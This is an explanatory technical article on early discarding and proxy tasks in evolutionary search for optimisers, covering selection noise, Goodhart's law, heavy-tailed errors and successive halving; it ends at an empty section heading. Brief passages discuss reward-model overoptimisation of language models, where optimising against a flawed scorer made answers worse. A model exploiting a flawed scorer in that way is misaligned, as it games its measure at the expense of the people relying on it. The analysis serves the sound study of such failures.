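# Early stopping on cheap proxy tasks in evolutionary search for optimisers and other learned components

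## How an evolutionary search scores and discards its candidates

Evolutionary search is a way to design part of a machine-learning system. The part may be a neural network's architecture, the loss function that training minimises, or the optimiser, which is the rule that changes the network's weights after each batch of training data. A program keeps a collection of designs, copies the better ones with small random changes, tests the copies and discards weaker or older designs. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at Google used the method to find image classifiers, variants of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a new optimiser.

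The real test of an optimiser is a full-scale training run, which takes too much compute to repeat for each of the tens of thousands of designs in a search. The search therefore scores each design, or *candidate*, on a smaller job, and many searches stop that job early if the score looks poor. The score used to rank candidates is called their *fitness*. The quality of the search is limited by how closely the ranking on the small job matches the ranking on the large one.

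### One cycle of the search

Suppose the collection, called the population, holds five candidates. From oldest to newest they are A, B, C, D and E, with fitness 0.71, 0.64, 0.80, 0.69 and 0.75. The search draws three at random, say B, D and E. E has the highest fitness of the three, so it becomes the parent. C has a higher fitness than E but was not drawn. The search copies E, makes one random change to the copy, tests the new candidate F and adds it to the population. It then removes A, the oldest, to keep the number at five. The next cycle starts from B, C, D, E and F.

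Tournament selection means drawing a few candidates and breeding from the best of them. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used it in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, keeping a population of 100 architectures and drawing 25 at a time until they had trained 20,000 networks. Each mutation was a small random change, such as rewiring an input inside the network or replacing one operation with another from a fixed list. The run took about seven days on 450 graphics processors.

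The more candidates each tournament draws, the more strongly selection favours the current best. Drawing one candidate is close to random search, since any candidate can become a parent whatever its score. *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (2017) describes draws of 5% of the population. A later search for optimisers drew only two candidates from a population of a thousand, which favours the best only weakly, because a middling candidate wins about half of its tournaments.

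Searches differ more on which candidates to remove. The older custom is to remove the worst of a random draw, while the 2017 search removed none and let the population grow. Real and colleagues removed the oldest, arguing that keeping the best candidates for as long as they stay best makes a search settle on a few good designs too soon. Removal by age also limits the effect of noise in the scores. The same network gets different scores when trained from different random starting weights, so if only bad scores lead to removal, a mediocre design with one lucky score can stay and produce offspring for the whole search. Under removal by age, it is removed after 100 further candidates, and its design survives only through descendants that scored well in their own tests.

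### Optimisers as candidates

When the candidate is an optimiser, the thing that the search copies and mutates can be a short program. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, started from AdamW, the usual hand-designed optimiser, written as a few lines of code. Each mutation inserted a line, deleted a line or altered one argument of a line. The rule that came out, which they named Lion, has three lines if one leaves aside its weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero):

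```
c = 0.9·m + 0.1·g
w = w − η·sign(c)
m = 0.99·m + 0.01·g
```

Here w is one weight of the network, g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight on the current batch, m is a running average of past slopes, and η is the step size. The first line blends the average with the newest slope. The second keeps only the sign of the blend, so every weight moves up or down by η. The third updates the average. If m is 0.5 and the new slope is −1, then the blend c is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 and the weight goes down by η, although the new slope alone would have moved it up. A mutation might halve the 0.9 or replace the sign with another function, and the search would then score the altered program by using it to train a network.

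A learned optimiser can also be a small neural network. The one in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) takes in the slope and other measurements for each weight, outputs two numbers a and b, and adds exp(a)·b to the weight. Finding good values for the optimiser's own weights takes two nested loops. The inner loop uses the optimiser to train a network for a number of steps, the *unroll length*. The outer loop, called *meta-training*, scores the result and adjusts the optimiser. Metz and colleagues ran the outer loop with evolution strategies, which nudge all the optimiser's weights at random and then shift them towards the nudges that scored well, without a tournament. They wanted an optimiser for large modern networks, but running the search on such networks would again have taken too much compute, so they used around 6,000 small tasks,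 at first with unrolls of only 240 to 360 steps.

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out that the program form has a practical advantage, because a person can read an equation or a few lines of code and may find it easier to carry over to a new setting than a large set of coefficients. Some AI safety writers use "learned optimiser" differently, to mean a trained model that itself carries out a search when it runs.

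### What full evaluation would cost

In *The Evolved Transformer*, So, Liang and Le (2019) needed about 10 hours on one of Google's TPU chips to train a standard Transformer to its peak on English–German translation. Training 20,000 candidates for 10 hours each would take 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on one chip. With the 200 chips that So and colleagues used per search, a single run on one modest model would still take six weeks.

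Larger targets make full evaluation infeasible. Chen and colleagues tested each program for at most 20 minutes on one chip, but they wanted the optimiser for jobs that could be more than ten thousand times larger and took days on 512 newer chips. At ten thousand times 20 minutes, a single candidate would occupy one chip for 139 days, and 20,000 candidates would take about 7,600 years. Even with the short tests, one search used 100 chips for about 72 hours. It produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs but ran only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because a cache detected programs that computed the same thing as an earlier one.

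With a fixed amount of computation, a search has to choose between many rough tests and a few thorough ones. To compare the two, So and colleagues ran searches that each used about 446 million training steps. One version trained 1,486 candidates for the full 300,000 steps, and the other trained 14,857 candidates for 30,000. They then retrained the winners in full and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The short tests led to better winners on average, with a perplexity of 4.53 against 4.61. With three runs of each version and a spread of 0.07 among the short-test winners, that gap could be chance, but training each candidate for a tenth as long did no visible harm.

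### Proxy tasks and fidelity

The *target task* is the full-scale training job on which the chosen candidate has to do well. A *proxy task* is a substitute that takes less compute, and *fidelity* is how close an evaluation comes to the full one. For example, *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) uses the score after 15 epochs (passes through the training data) as a proxy for the score after 100.

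Carstensen, Mallik and colleagues (2025) formalise the idea in *Frozen Layers*. Their definition is for hyperparameters, settings such as the step size, but it applies to any candidate. Let f(λ) be the full score of candidate λ and f̂(λ, z) its score at fidelity z, where z could be a number of steps, an amount of data or a model size. For z to be usable, lower values must require fewer computing resources and higher values must reveal more about the full result. In practice, they take the second condition to mean that if one candidate beats another in the full evaluation, it should also beat it at fidelity z with probability above 1 − δ, where δ is small and shrinks as z grows. The resource savings are easy to verify in advance, but checking that the order holds requires full evaluations of at least a sample of candidates.

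The most common way to save compute is to train candidates for fewer steps. Real and colleagues trained each candidate for 25 epochs during the search and the finalists for 600. *Primer* (2021), which describes a search for more efficient Transformers, trained candidates for 7 hours instead of 24, because an ordinary Transformer comes within 90% of its 24-hour perplexity in that time. But that result covers only one network, so it doesn't show whether two candidates would rank in the same order at 7 hours as at 24.

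A search can also use a smaller model. The networks used during search in 2018 had half as many repeated modules per stack as the final ones, and narrower layers. Carstensen and colleagues instead kept the model at full size and trained only its last layers, leaving the rest at their random starting values. At the lowest setting, on a language model with 1.4 billion weights, this cut memory to a third or less and made each step at least four times as fast.

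A search can also save computation by using less data, either a sample of the real training set or a small artificial one. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, describes one method that designs its artificial data so that candidates rank in the same order as in full training. Another option is to use an easier task. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, long served as the proxy for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real and colleagues went further by reducing each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, which helped them test thousands of candidates per second on one processor core.

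A good proxy task cannot always be found. For their translation task, So and colleagues tried using a fraction of the data and training for much less time, but found no proxy that predicted well enough how a candidate would perform on the full task.

The fastest evaluation involves no training. A *zero-cost proxy* is a statistic computed from an untrained network after a single pass of data through it, which according to *ZAPS* (2026) cuts evaluation time from hours to seconds. Such statistics can compare architectures but not optimisers, because an optimiser changes nothing in a network before the first training step, so the statistic would be the same for any two optimisers applied to the same network.

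### Three meanings of "early stopping"

The subject here is *early discarding*: the search looks at a candidate's score partway through its evaluation and ends the evaluation if the score is poor. In *Primer* each candidate had to clear a series of *hurdles*, scores that it must reach to go on training, with the bar set at the median. This made the search 6.25 times cheaper and brought the average evaluation down from 7 hours to about 1.1. Successive halving, which keeps only the best fraction of a group at each stage, works on the same principle. The price is the slow starter. So and colleagues concede that a candidate which becomes strong only late in training may be lost, and argue that the compute saved on the many bad ones makes up for it. (They also speak of early stopping when all candidates get the same short run. In the terms used here that is simply a proxy task, since no candidate's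 own score decides when its run ends.)

In everyday machine learning, unlike in evolutionary search, early stopping means ending the training of a single network when its error on held-out data starts to rise, because more training would only fit the network to noise in its training set. Engineers do this to get a better network, though it can also save time.

Early stopping can also mean ending the whole search. Chen and colleagues tested the programs from their searches on a *meta-validation task*, which was about 500 times larger than the proxy and was kept out of the search. At some point, results on this task got worse while fitness on the proxy kept rising, which they call *meta-overfitting*. It began after about 15% of the search in one run and about 90% in another. The fitness curve doesn't show when it begins, so anyone who wants to stop the search there has to run the larger task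 as well.

### Rank correlation

Tournament selection uses only the order of the scores, so a candidate that wins narrowly is as sure to become a parent as one that wins by a large margin. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), an earlier survey, warns that low-compute evaluations usually underestimate performance, but if they lowered every candidate's score by ten points, the search would proceed exactly as before. Underestimation does harm when it lowers some scores more than others, because that can change their order.

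The usual measure of agreement between two orders is *rank correlation*, a number from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Take five candidates whose order on the proxy differs from their order on the target by one swapped pair of neighbours:

| Candidate | Rank on target | Rank on proxy | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
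| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With no ties, Spearman's coefficient equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of candidates. Here that is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. For Kendall's coefficient, the five candidates form ten pairs, nine in the same order on both tasks and one reversed, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

The same two lists get 0.90 or 0.80 depending on the formula, so a Spearman figure from one paper can't be compared directly with a Kendall figure from another. *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a range of zero-cost proxies on a public table of 15,625 architectures. On CIFAR-10, counting the arithmetic operations in each network reaches 0.799 by Spearman and 0.623 by Kendall. The Kendall figure means that, ties aside, about 81% of pairs are in the right order. The paper's own, far more elaborate statistic does only somewhat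 better, at 0.857 and 0.669. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) cites earlier findings that many zero-cost proxies depend heavily on the number of weights in a network, so a respectable correlation may reflect little more than the tendency of bigger networks to do better.

Rank correlation also gives mistakes at the top and bottom of the list equal weight. Had the proxy swapped A and B instead of B and C, the coefficients would still be 0.90 and 0.80, but the search would have picked the wrong candidate. *A Survey on Computationally Efficient Neural Architecture Search* (2022) mentions a case in which the best of 250 promising networks ranked 70th on a low-compute evaluation. If the other 249 had kept their order, Spearman's coefficient would have been 0.998, yet a search that sent only its top 50 on to full training would have discarded the best network.

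## What follows in theory from selecting on an imperfect score

A proxy score can differ from a candidate's true value because of noise or bias. Noise changes from one evaluation to the next, for example because the network starts from different random weights. Bias remains when the evaluation is repeated. Selecting on a score with ordinary noise makes the winner look better than it is, but stricter selection still finds better candidates on average. With bias, a search can reach a point where each generation scores higher on the proxy than the last but does worse on the target.

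### Noise and the winner's overestimate

Let V be a candidate's true value on the target task and S = V + E its score, where the error E does not depend on V. Suppose that both follow normal distributions, and measure them from the average candidate, so that their means are zero. Write E[V | S] for the average true value of all candidates with score S. For normal variables this average lies on a straight line through zero, with slope λ:

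```
E[V | S] = λS,   λ = Cov(V, S) / var(S) = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))
```

The last step uses independence, which makes Cov(V, S) equal to var(V) and var(S) equal to the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, λ is one half, and a high score is due as much to luck as to quality.

Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates, with both variances equal to 1, and picks the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winner scores about 4.6. Its true value averages half of that, about 2.3. The best of the 1,000 candidates has a true value of about 3.2, so selecting on the noisy score loses nearly one standard deviation of true value, although the winner is still better than roughly 99% of the pool.

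Each of the 1,000 scores was an unbiased estimate. The overestimate comes from choosing the highest, which is likely to include a lucky error. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper about business decisions. If three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The overestimate shrinks when the true values differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives 0.54 for true values spaced one standard deviation apart and 0.07 for values spaced three apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 for the first of these because of a mistake in the simulation.) An evolutionary search tends towards the high end of this range, since late in the run many candidates are close relatives with nearly the same true value.

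One remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post looking back at the idea, both Smith and Winkler's paper and an article published a year later used it. The method treats the candidates' true values as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards that distribution's mean. In the normal model this means multiplying each score by λ, which corrects the winner's score from 4.6 to 2.3.

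Shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change their order, so a tournament would pick the same parents. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3.0 in a single run with error variance 1, and another averages 2.0 over four runs, which cuts its error variance to 0.25. Their factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so the estimates are 1.5 and 1.6, and the second candidate is the better choice despite its lower score. This matters in searches with hurdles, where some candidates get much longer evaluations than others.

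When all candidates' scores are equally noisy, a search can choose better only by reducing the noise. In the normal model, the winner's average true value is the expected maximum for the number of candidates, times the correlation between S and V, times the standard deviation of V. Testing 1,000 candidates once each gives 3.24 × 0.71 = 2.3. With the same 1,000 evaluations, testing 250 candidates four times each gives 2.82 × 0.89 = 2.5, but testing 125 candidates eight times each gives only about 2.4. Some repetition helps here because the noise is as large as the differences between candidates. With much less noise, it would be better to test more candidates once each.

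A fresh evaluation of the winner also averages 2.3, because the error in the new evaluation played no part in the choice. An ordinary error bar around the original 4.6 is no substitute for it, because conventional confidence intervals are also unreliable after selection, as Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) point out in *Inference on Winners*.

### A two-feature model of bias

Repeating an evaluation averages out only the part of the error that changes between runs. For example, an optimiser may do well over 300 steps because it takes large early steps that leave the network in a poor position for the next 100,000. It will do well in every 300-step run, whatever the random starting weights, so averaging a hundred such runs will measure its short-run performance precisely without showing how it performs in longer training.

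A small model shows what selection does with an error of this kind. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any actual search. Each candidate has two features, a and b, which vary independently. Feature a helps on both tasks. Feature b helps on the proxy and does half as much harm on the target:

```
S = a + b
V = a − 0.5b
```

At the start, let a have variance 4 and b variance 1. Because the features are independent, the covariance of S and V is var(a) − 0.5·var(b) = 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, and their correlation is 0.76. The proxy would look quite good if tested on these candidates, because most of the differences in score come from a, which also matters on the target.

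Selection reduces variation in the features it favours, since candidates with a low a leave few descendants. Mutation supplies new variation, but perhaps less in a than in b, because there may be fewer ways to improve an update rule in general than to suit it to one small task. Suppose that after some generations the variance of a has dropped to 0.25 while mutation has kept the variance of b at 1. The covariance between score and true value is now 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the correlation is −0.32. The proxy task and the scoring rule have not changed, but candidates now differ mainly in b, so a higher score usually means a lower true value.

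### The change per generation

Animal breeders have long used the breeder's equation, R = h²s, to calculate the effect of one round of selection. Here s is the difference in a trait between the selected parents and the whole population, h² is the heritability (the share of the trait's variance that passes to offspring), and R is the resulting change in the next generation. In the noise model, a copy of a candidate inherits its true value but not the error in its score, so h² equals λ. If the parents score 2 above average and λ is one half, their offspring will score 1 above average, ignoring mutation.

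To follow V as well as S, one needs the more general equation from George Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970). Let z be anything measurable about a candidate, w its number of offspring and d the difference in z between the offspring and their parent. With a bar for the population average, the change in z over a generation is

```
Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + (average of w·d)/w̄
```

The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of imperfect copying. Price noted that the equation also covers selection outside genetics. In his example, students' chances of passing a university course vary with IQ, and the equation gives the difference in average IQ between those who start the course and those who finish it. Frank (1995) discusses extending the equation to trial-and-error learning, and z could also be a property of a computer program.

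Two assumptions turn it into a formula for the two-feature model. Suppose mutations change a and b at random but leave their averages alone, so that the copying term is zero. Suppose also that the number of offspring rises in a straight line with the score, w/w̄ = 1 + β(S − S̄), where β measures how strongly selection favours high scores. Then Δz̄ = β·Cov(S, z), and putting S and V in the place of z gives

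```
ΔS̄ = β·(var(a) + var(b))
ΔV̄ = β·(var(a) − 0.5·var(b))
```

The average score always rises. The average true value rises only as long as var(a) is more than half of var(b). With β = 0.1, the two stages of the example look like this:

| | At the start | After selection has used up most of a |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a | 4 | 0.25 |
| Variance of b | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of S and V | 0.76 | −0.32 |
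| Change in average score per generation | +0.50 | +0.125 |
| Change in average true value per generation | +0.35 | −0.025 |

If the variances then stay constant, ten more generations raise the average score by 1.25 and lower the average true value by 0.25. From the scores alone, the search would appear to be slowing down but still making progress.

*Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (Queller, 2017) derives the breeder's equation and Lande and Arnold's version for several traits from Price's equation, and states what each step requires. The breeder's equation requires that inherited qualities affect reproduction only through the trait under selection, and that the trait's effect on reproduction is linear. The first condition mostly holds in a search that ranks purely by score, because candidates can have offspring only through their scores. A tournament selects by rank, so the effect of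 score on reproduction isn't linear. But if the average V at a given S is a linear function of S, the change in V still equals the change in S due to selection times the slope of that function, for any rule that favours high scores. The slope is 3.5/5 = 0.7 at the start and −0.25/1.25 = −0.2 later.

Other assumptions are less safe. Random edits to a working program usually damage it, so the copying term is probably negative, and both averages would rise more slowly or fall faster than in the table. The features also don't stay independent. Candidates that pass a high threshold with a low a must have a high b, so selection creates a negative correlation between a and b, which lowers the covariance of S and V further.

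The formula also covers only one generation at a time, using that generation's variances. If a mutation adds new variation in a, the true value starts to rise again. If b also loses variation, the covariance in the example turns positive once b's variance falls below 0.5. So the reversal depends on the supply of mutations, which can't be inferred from a correlation measured at the start.

### Four types of proxy failure

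Goodhart's law is the general idea that a measure stops working once someone optimises for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities in monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types and, in a footnote, lists evolutionary selection among the pressures that can cause them.

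*Regressional* failure is the type that the noise model describes. Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error, so the true value falls short of the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the easiest type to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayes' rule, which means multiplying by λ when the distributions are normal.

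In *extremal* failure, selection moves the candidates into a region where the relation between score and true value differs from the one people observed. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the relation was only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, and selection moves beyond the stretch where it fits. In the other, the relation changes at some point, as when a gauge reads too low because the wind is too strong for it. An optimiser that shrinks its step size very quickly could show extremal failure. The shrinking may help over a few hundred steps, but over 100,000 the network's weights would almost stop changing. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to foresee than regressional failure, because typical candidates show no sign of it.

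*Causal* failure comes from acting on something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length in language models. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Architecture searches face a similar problem with the number of weights, which predicts accuracy fairly well among ordinary networks. A mutation that adds weights with no influence on the output would raise the count without changing the accuracy. Evolutionary search is exposed to this problem because it alters designs through mutation as well as selecting among them.

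The *adversarial* type requires another party that exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. Update rules have no goals, so this type does not arise in the searches described so far, though it may become relevant where a language model writes the candidates.

The two-feature model does not fit neatly into one type. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which the measure has several causes and the goal shares only some of them. It counts as regressional if the extra cause behaves like ordinary noise, and as extremal if it is distributed differently. Feature b is close to the regressional version in the starting population, but by the later stage the original relation between score and value no longer holds. For someone running a search, the useful distinction is between noise and the other types, because more evaluations of the same kind help only against noise.

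### Heavy-tailed error

So far the errors have followed a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is almost always because one of them is enormous.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that one candidate in a thousand triggers a fault in the scoring program that adds somewhere between 50 and 150 points, while true values have a standard deviation of 1 and other errors are negligible. A search through 100 candidates will probably not meet the fault, and its winner is then worth about 2.5. A search through 10,000 will meet it about ten times. The winner is whichever of those ten got the largest bonus, and its true value is on average close to that of a candidate picked at random. The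 larger search has done worse. (These errors have an upper limit, so they are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but over the range in question they act as if they were.)

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Select all candidates with a score above some bar, and let the bar rise without limit. The average true value of the selected candidates falls back to that of the whole population, so that selection gains nothing, under these conditions:

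- the true value and the error are independent, and the true value has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, meaning that for very high bars the sum of two errors clears the bar about twice as often as a single error does;
- the tail of the true value is thinner than the tail of the error by more than a factor proportional to the height of the bar.

They also prove the opposite result for light tails. If error and true value are independent, the true value has a finite mean but no upper limit, and the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, then the average true value of the selected candidates grows without limit.

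El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look at the correlation between score and true value within the top fraction of scores, as that fraction gets smaller. They too assume independence in the following cases:

| True value | Error | Among the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation stays positive and falls very slowly towards zero |
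| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation is zero and the average true value stops rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law with exponent above 3 | Correlation turns negative and the average true value falls |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the true value | Correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the true value | Correlation turns negative |

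The second and third rows differ because of how far an error overshoots. If an exponential error exceeds the gap between a candidate's true value and the bar, it does so by the same amount on average, whatever the gap's size. Once the bar is above the highest possible true value, raising it further therefore doesn't change the average true value of the selected candidates. If the error averages 0.1, that average stays at about 0.9.

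When errors follow a power law, candidates whose true values are further below the bar overshoot it by more, on average, if they pass. With exponent 4, an error that exceeds x is on average 1.5 times x. If the bar is 10, a candidate with true value 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and scores 15 on average when it does. A candidate with true value 1 needs an error of at least 9 and scores 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 on average, so among candidates that pass, the worse ones have higher scores on average.

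This can happen even when the proxy's overall correlation is very high. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculation for the third row, the correlation was above 0.99 over all candidates but negative near the top. From cases like this they suggest a rule of thumb that the fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.99 would then justify keeping the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. No real proxy is that good, but the rule is much too strict when the error is normal. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the correlation was 0.71 and picking the single best score still helped. Even with heavy tails, the reversal can require very strong selection. In one of their calculations, where both quantities follow power laws, it appears only once selection keeps about one candidate in four million, while a typical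 search evaluates only about 20,000.

These theorems describe what happens as the bar for selection rises without limit, but many proxy scores are bounded. An accuracy, for example, lies between 0 and 1, so its error is bounded too. The outcome of a real search depends on whether the highest scores it reaches come mainly from true value or mainly from error. Kwa and colleagues mention bounding the score as a protection in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the size of its rewards. This would not help in a tournament unless it created ties, because the order of the scores decides the winner and would otherwise stay the same.

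These results assume independent errors, so they don't cover cases like the two-feature model, where the error and the true value both depend on b. Kwa and colleagues give an example of what dependence can do. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Candidates with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored perfectly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. Yet a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a mediocre candidate with a lucky error, because a true value of 10 is rarer by many orders of magnitude. However high the score threshold, the selected candidates have an average true value of no more than about 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the error again averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has its thickest tails where the true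 value is worst. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse dependence in more detail. When true value and error are both normal, possibly correlated, and the true value has the larger variance, stricter selection keeps raising the average true value, even though the correlation among the selected candidates goes to zero. They call this case benign. The two-feature model meets their condition at first: the error S − V is 1.5b, with variance 2.25, and V has variance 4.25. Stricter selection is therefore always better in a single round from the starting population. Once selection has removed most of the variation in a, the variance of V is only 0.5 and the condition fails. The harm in that model comes from selecting over many generations, which an analysis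 of a fixed pool of candidates would miss.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also analyse a case in which poor candidates tend to get the largest errors. As the selection threshold rises, the true value of the selected candidates falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, the reverse of what the independent cases suggest. Knowing how heavy the tails are is therefore not enough to predict the effect of selection. Kwa and colleagues came to a similar view after testing two reward models, networks that predict how people would rate a language model's answers. The scores looked light-tailed, but in earlier experiments on other reward models, strong optimisation had made answers worse. They think the likely explanation is that errors depend on true quality.

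### Correlation among candidates that selection has produced

A natural way to check a proxy before a search is to train a sample of random candidates in full and compute the correlation between their proxy scores and their full-training scores. This correlation describes random candidates, but the search will spend most of its time choosing among candidates that are not random.

Even without any bias, the correlation is lower near the top. In the noise model with equal variances, it is 0.71 over the whole population, 0.38 within the top 10% of scores and 0.30 within the top 1%. The noise is just as large among the top candidates, but their scores differ less, so a larger share of the remaining differences is luck. A random sample of 200 contains only about two candidates from the top 1%, too few to reveal the lower correlation there. The lower correlation is a reason to test the finalists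 more thoroughly, but selecting on the score still makes sense because the highest-scoring candidate is still the best choice in this model.

In the two-feature model, the correlation falls from 0.76 to −0.32, at which point further selection does harm. Chen and colleagues observed meta-overfitting in their search for optimisers, with fitness still rising while results on a larger task got worse. This model would produce that pattern, but so could an extremal failure, so the curves alone don't identify the cause.

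Adding evolved candidates to the sample isn't enough if one computes a single correlation for all of them. Suppose that by the late stage of the two-feature model the average of a has risen by 6 and the average of b by 3. Late candidates then score 9 points higher than early ones on average, and their true value is 4.5 points higher. In an equal mix of early and late candidates, the correlation is 0.89, better than in the starting population, because the late group is much higher on both measures. But by then the search is choosing only among late candidates, where the correlation is −0.32, and one has to compare candidates from the same generation to see this.

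## Rules for dropping candidates early and the conditions under which they are safe

Once a search has dropped a candidate early, it collects no more evidence about it, so a mistake at this point usually goes unnoticed.

Most rules for discarding candidates early come from hyperparameter tuning. They had to be adapted for evolutionary search because its candidates arrive one after another and have offspring.

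### Successive halving

Successive halving starts many candidates on short runs, keeps the best fraction, trains the survivors for longer and repeats this until one is left. Despite the name, the fraction need not be a half. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, give a schedule for 81 candidates that keeps the best third each time:

| Candidates | Units of training for each | Cost of the stage |
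|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 1 | 81 | 81 |

A unit could be one pass through the training data. The five stages take 405 units if every stage trains its candidates from scratch, or 297 if survivors resume from their saved weights. Training all 81 candidates for 81 units each would take 6,561. The reduction comes mainly from the first cut, which removes 54 candidates after 1/81 of a full run.

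### When an early ranking is certain to hold

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, worked out a condition under which such a cut is safe. Let ℓ₁(t) and ℓ₂(t) be the losses of two candidates after t units of training, where lower is better, and let ν₁ and ν₂ be the values that these losses approach in the long run. Candidate 1 is the better one, so ν₁ is below ν₂. For each candidate, let γ(t) be the furthest that its loss can be from its final value at time t or later. Then

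```
if  γ₁(t) + γ₂(t) < ν₂ − ν₁   then   ℓ₁(t) < ℓ₂(t)
```

This follows because, at time t, the better candidate's loss is at most ν₁ + γ₁(t), the other's is at least ν₂ − γ₂(t), and the condition makes the first bound smaller than the second. Dropping the candidate with the higher loss is therefore safe once the two curves together can move by less than the gap between their final values.

Two invented candidates show what can happen before that point. The fast starter's loss is 3.0 + 1/t, and the slow starter's is 2.8 + 5/t.

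| Units of training | Fast starter | Slow starter | Furthest both can still move, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 7.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 4.47 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 3.11 | 3.36 | 0.67 |
| 27 | 3.04 | 2.99 | 0.22 |
| 81 | 3.01 | 2.86 | 0.07 |

The slow starter is better in the end by 0.2, but the curves cross only at 20 units. The condition holds from 31 units on, when 6/t is below 0.2. In the schedule for 81 candidates, the slow starter would have to survive cuts after 1, 3 and 9 units, and its loss is higher than the fast starter's each time. If 27 or more of the other candidates resemble the fast starter, the first cut removes the slow starter.

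A smaller final gap means waiting longer before it is safe to drop a candidate. With a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.2, these two curves would meet the condition only after more than 300 units. Gaps this small are common late in an evolutionary search.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be. Two curves that always stay 0.1 apart are in the right order from the first step, however far both still have to fall. Dropping candidates early does harm when some have much more left to gain than others. Tables of completed training runs can show how often real curves cross.

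Jamieson and Talwalkar use the condition to derive a budget large enough for successive halving to find the best candidate. This budget depends on the slowest curve in the group and on how far the other candidates' final losses are from the best. They compare successive halving with an even split of the budget among all candidates, in an example where the final losses are evenly spaced and the curves settle roughly as 1/t. Apart from a common factor, successive halving then needs about 4n·log₂(n) units for n candidates, while an even split can need n². For 1,000 candidates, that is about 40,000 against 1,000,000.

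If the budget is too small for this guarantee, a weaker one still limits how far the chosen candidate can be from the best. Jamieson and Talwalkar describe it as a fallback that keeps successive halving from doing much worse than dividing the budget evenly. But with 64 candidates and curves that settle as 1/t, their limit for successive halving is 36 times as large as the one for even division.

Nobody can check the condition while a search is running. The losses so far don't limit how far a curve may still fall, so Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that, without further assumptions, one can neither rule out any candidate as the best nor confirm that one is. Their case for using successive halving anyway is partly experimental. With 100 settings of a kernel classifier, a small model by today's standards, it reached the same low error more than ten times faster than dividing training evenly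 among them.

Some newer rules make the further assumptions explicit and rank candidates by their predicted final score. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes stopping runs based on their predicted performance, with successive halving as a special case. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) presents a version of successive halving that combines prior expectations with the curve so far and keeps the candidates with the highest expected value at the target fidelity.

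A forecast would keep the slow starter in the example from being dropped. If we know that its loss has the form a + b/t, we can calculate from the values after 1 and 3 units that it will approach 2.8. But if both losses actually fall with 1/√t, the same calculation predicts final losses of 4.63 for the slow starter and 3.37 for the fast one, even though the slow starter still has the lower loss in any run longer than 400 units. Li and colleagues warn that rules with built-in assumptions about the shape of the curves can perform drastically worse when those assumptions are wrong.

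### Hyperband and ASHA

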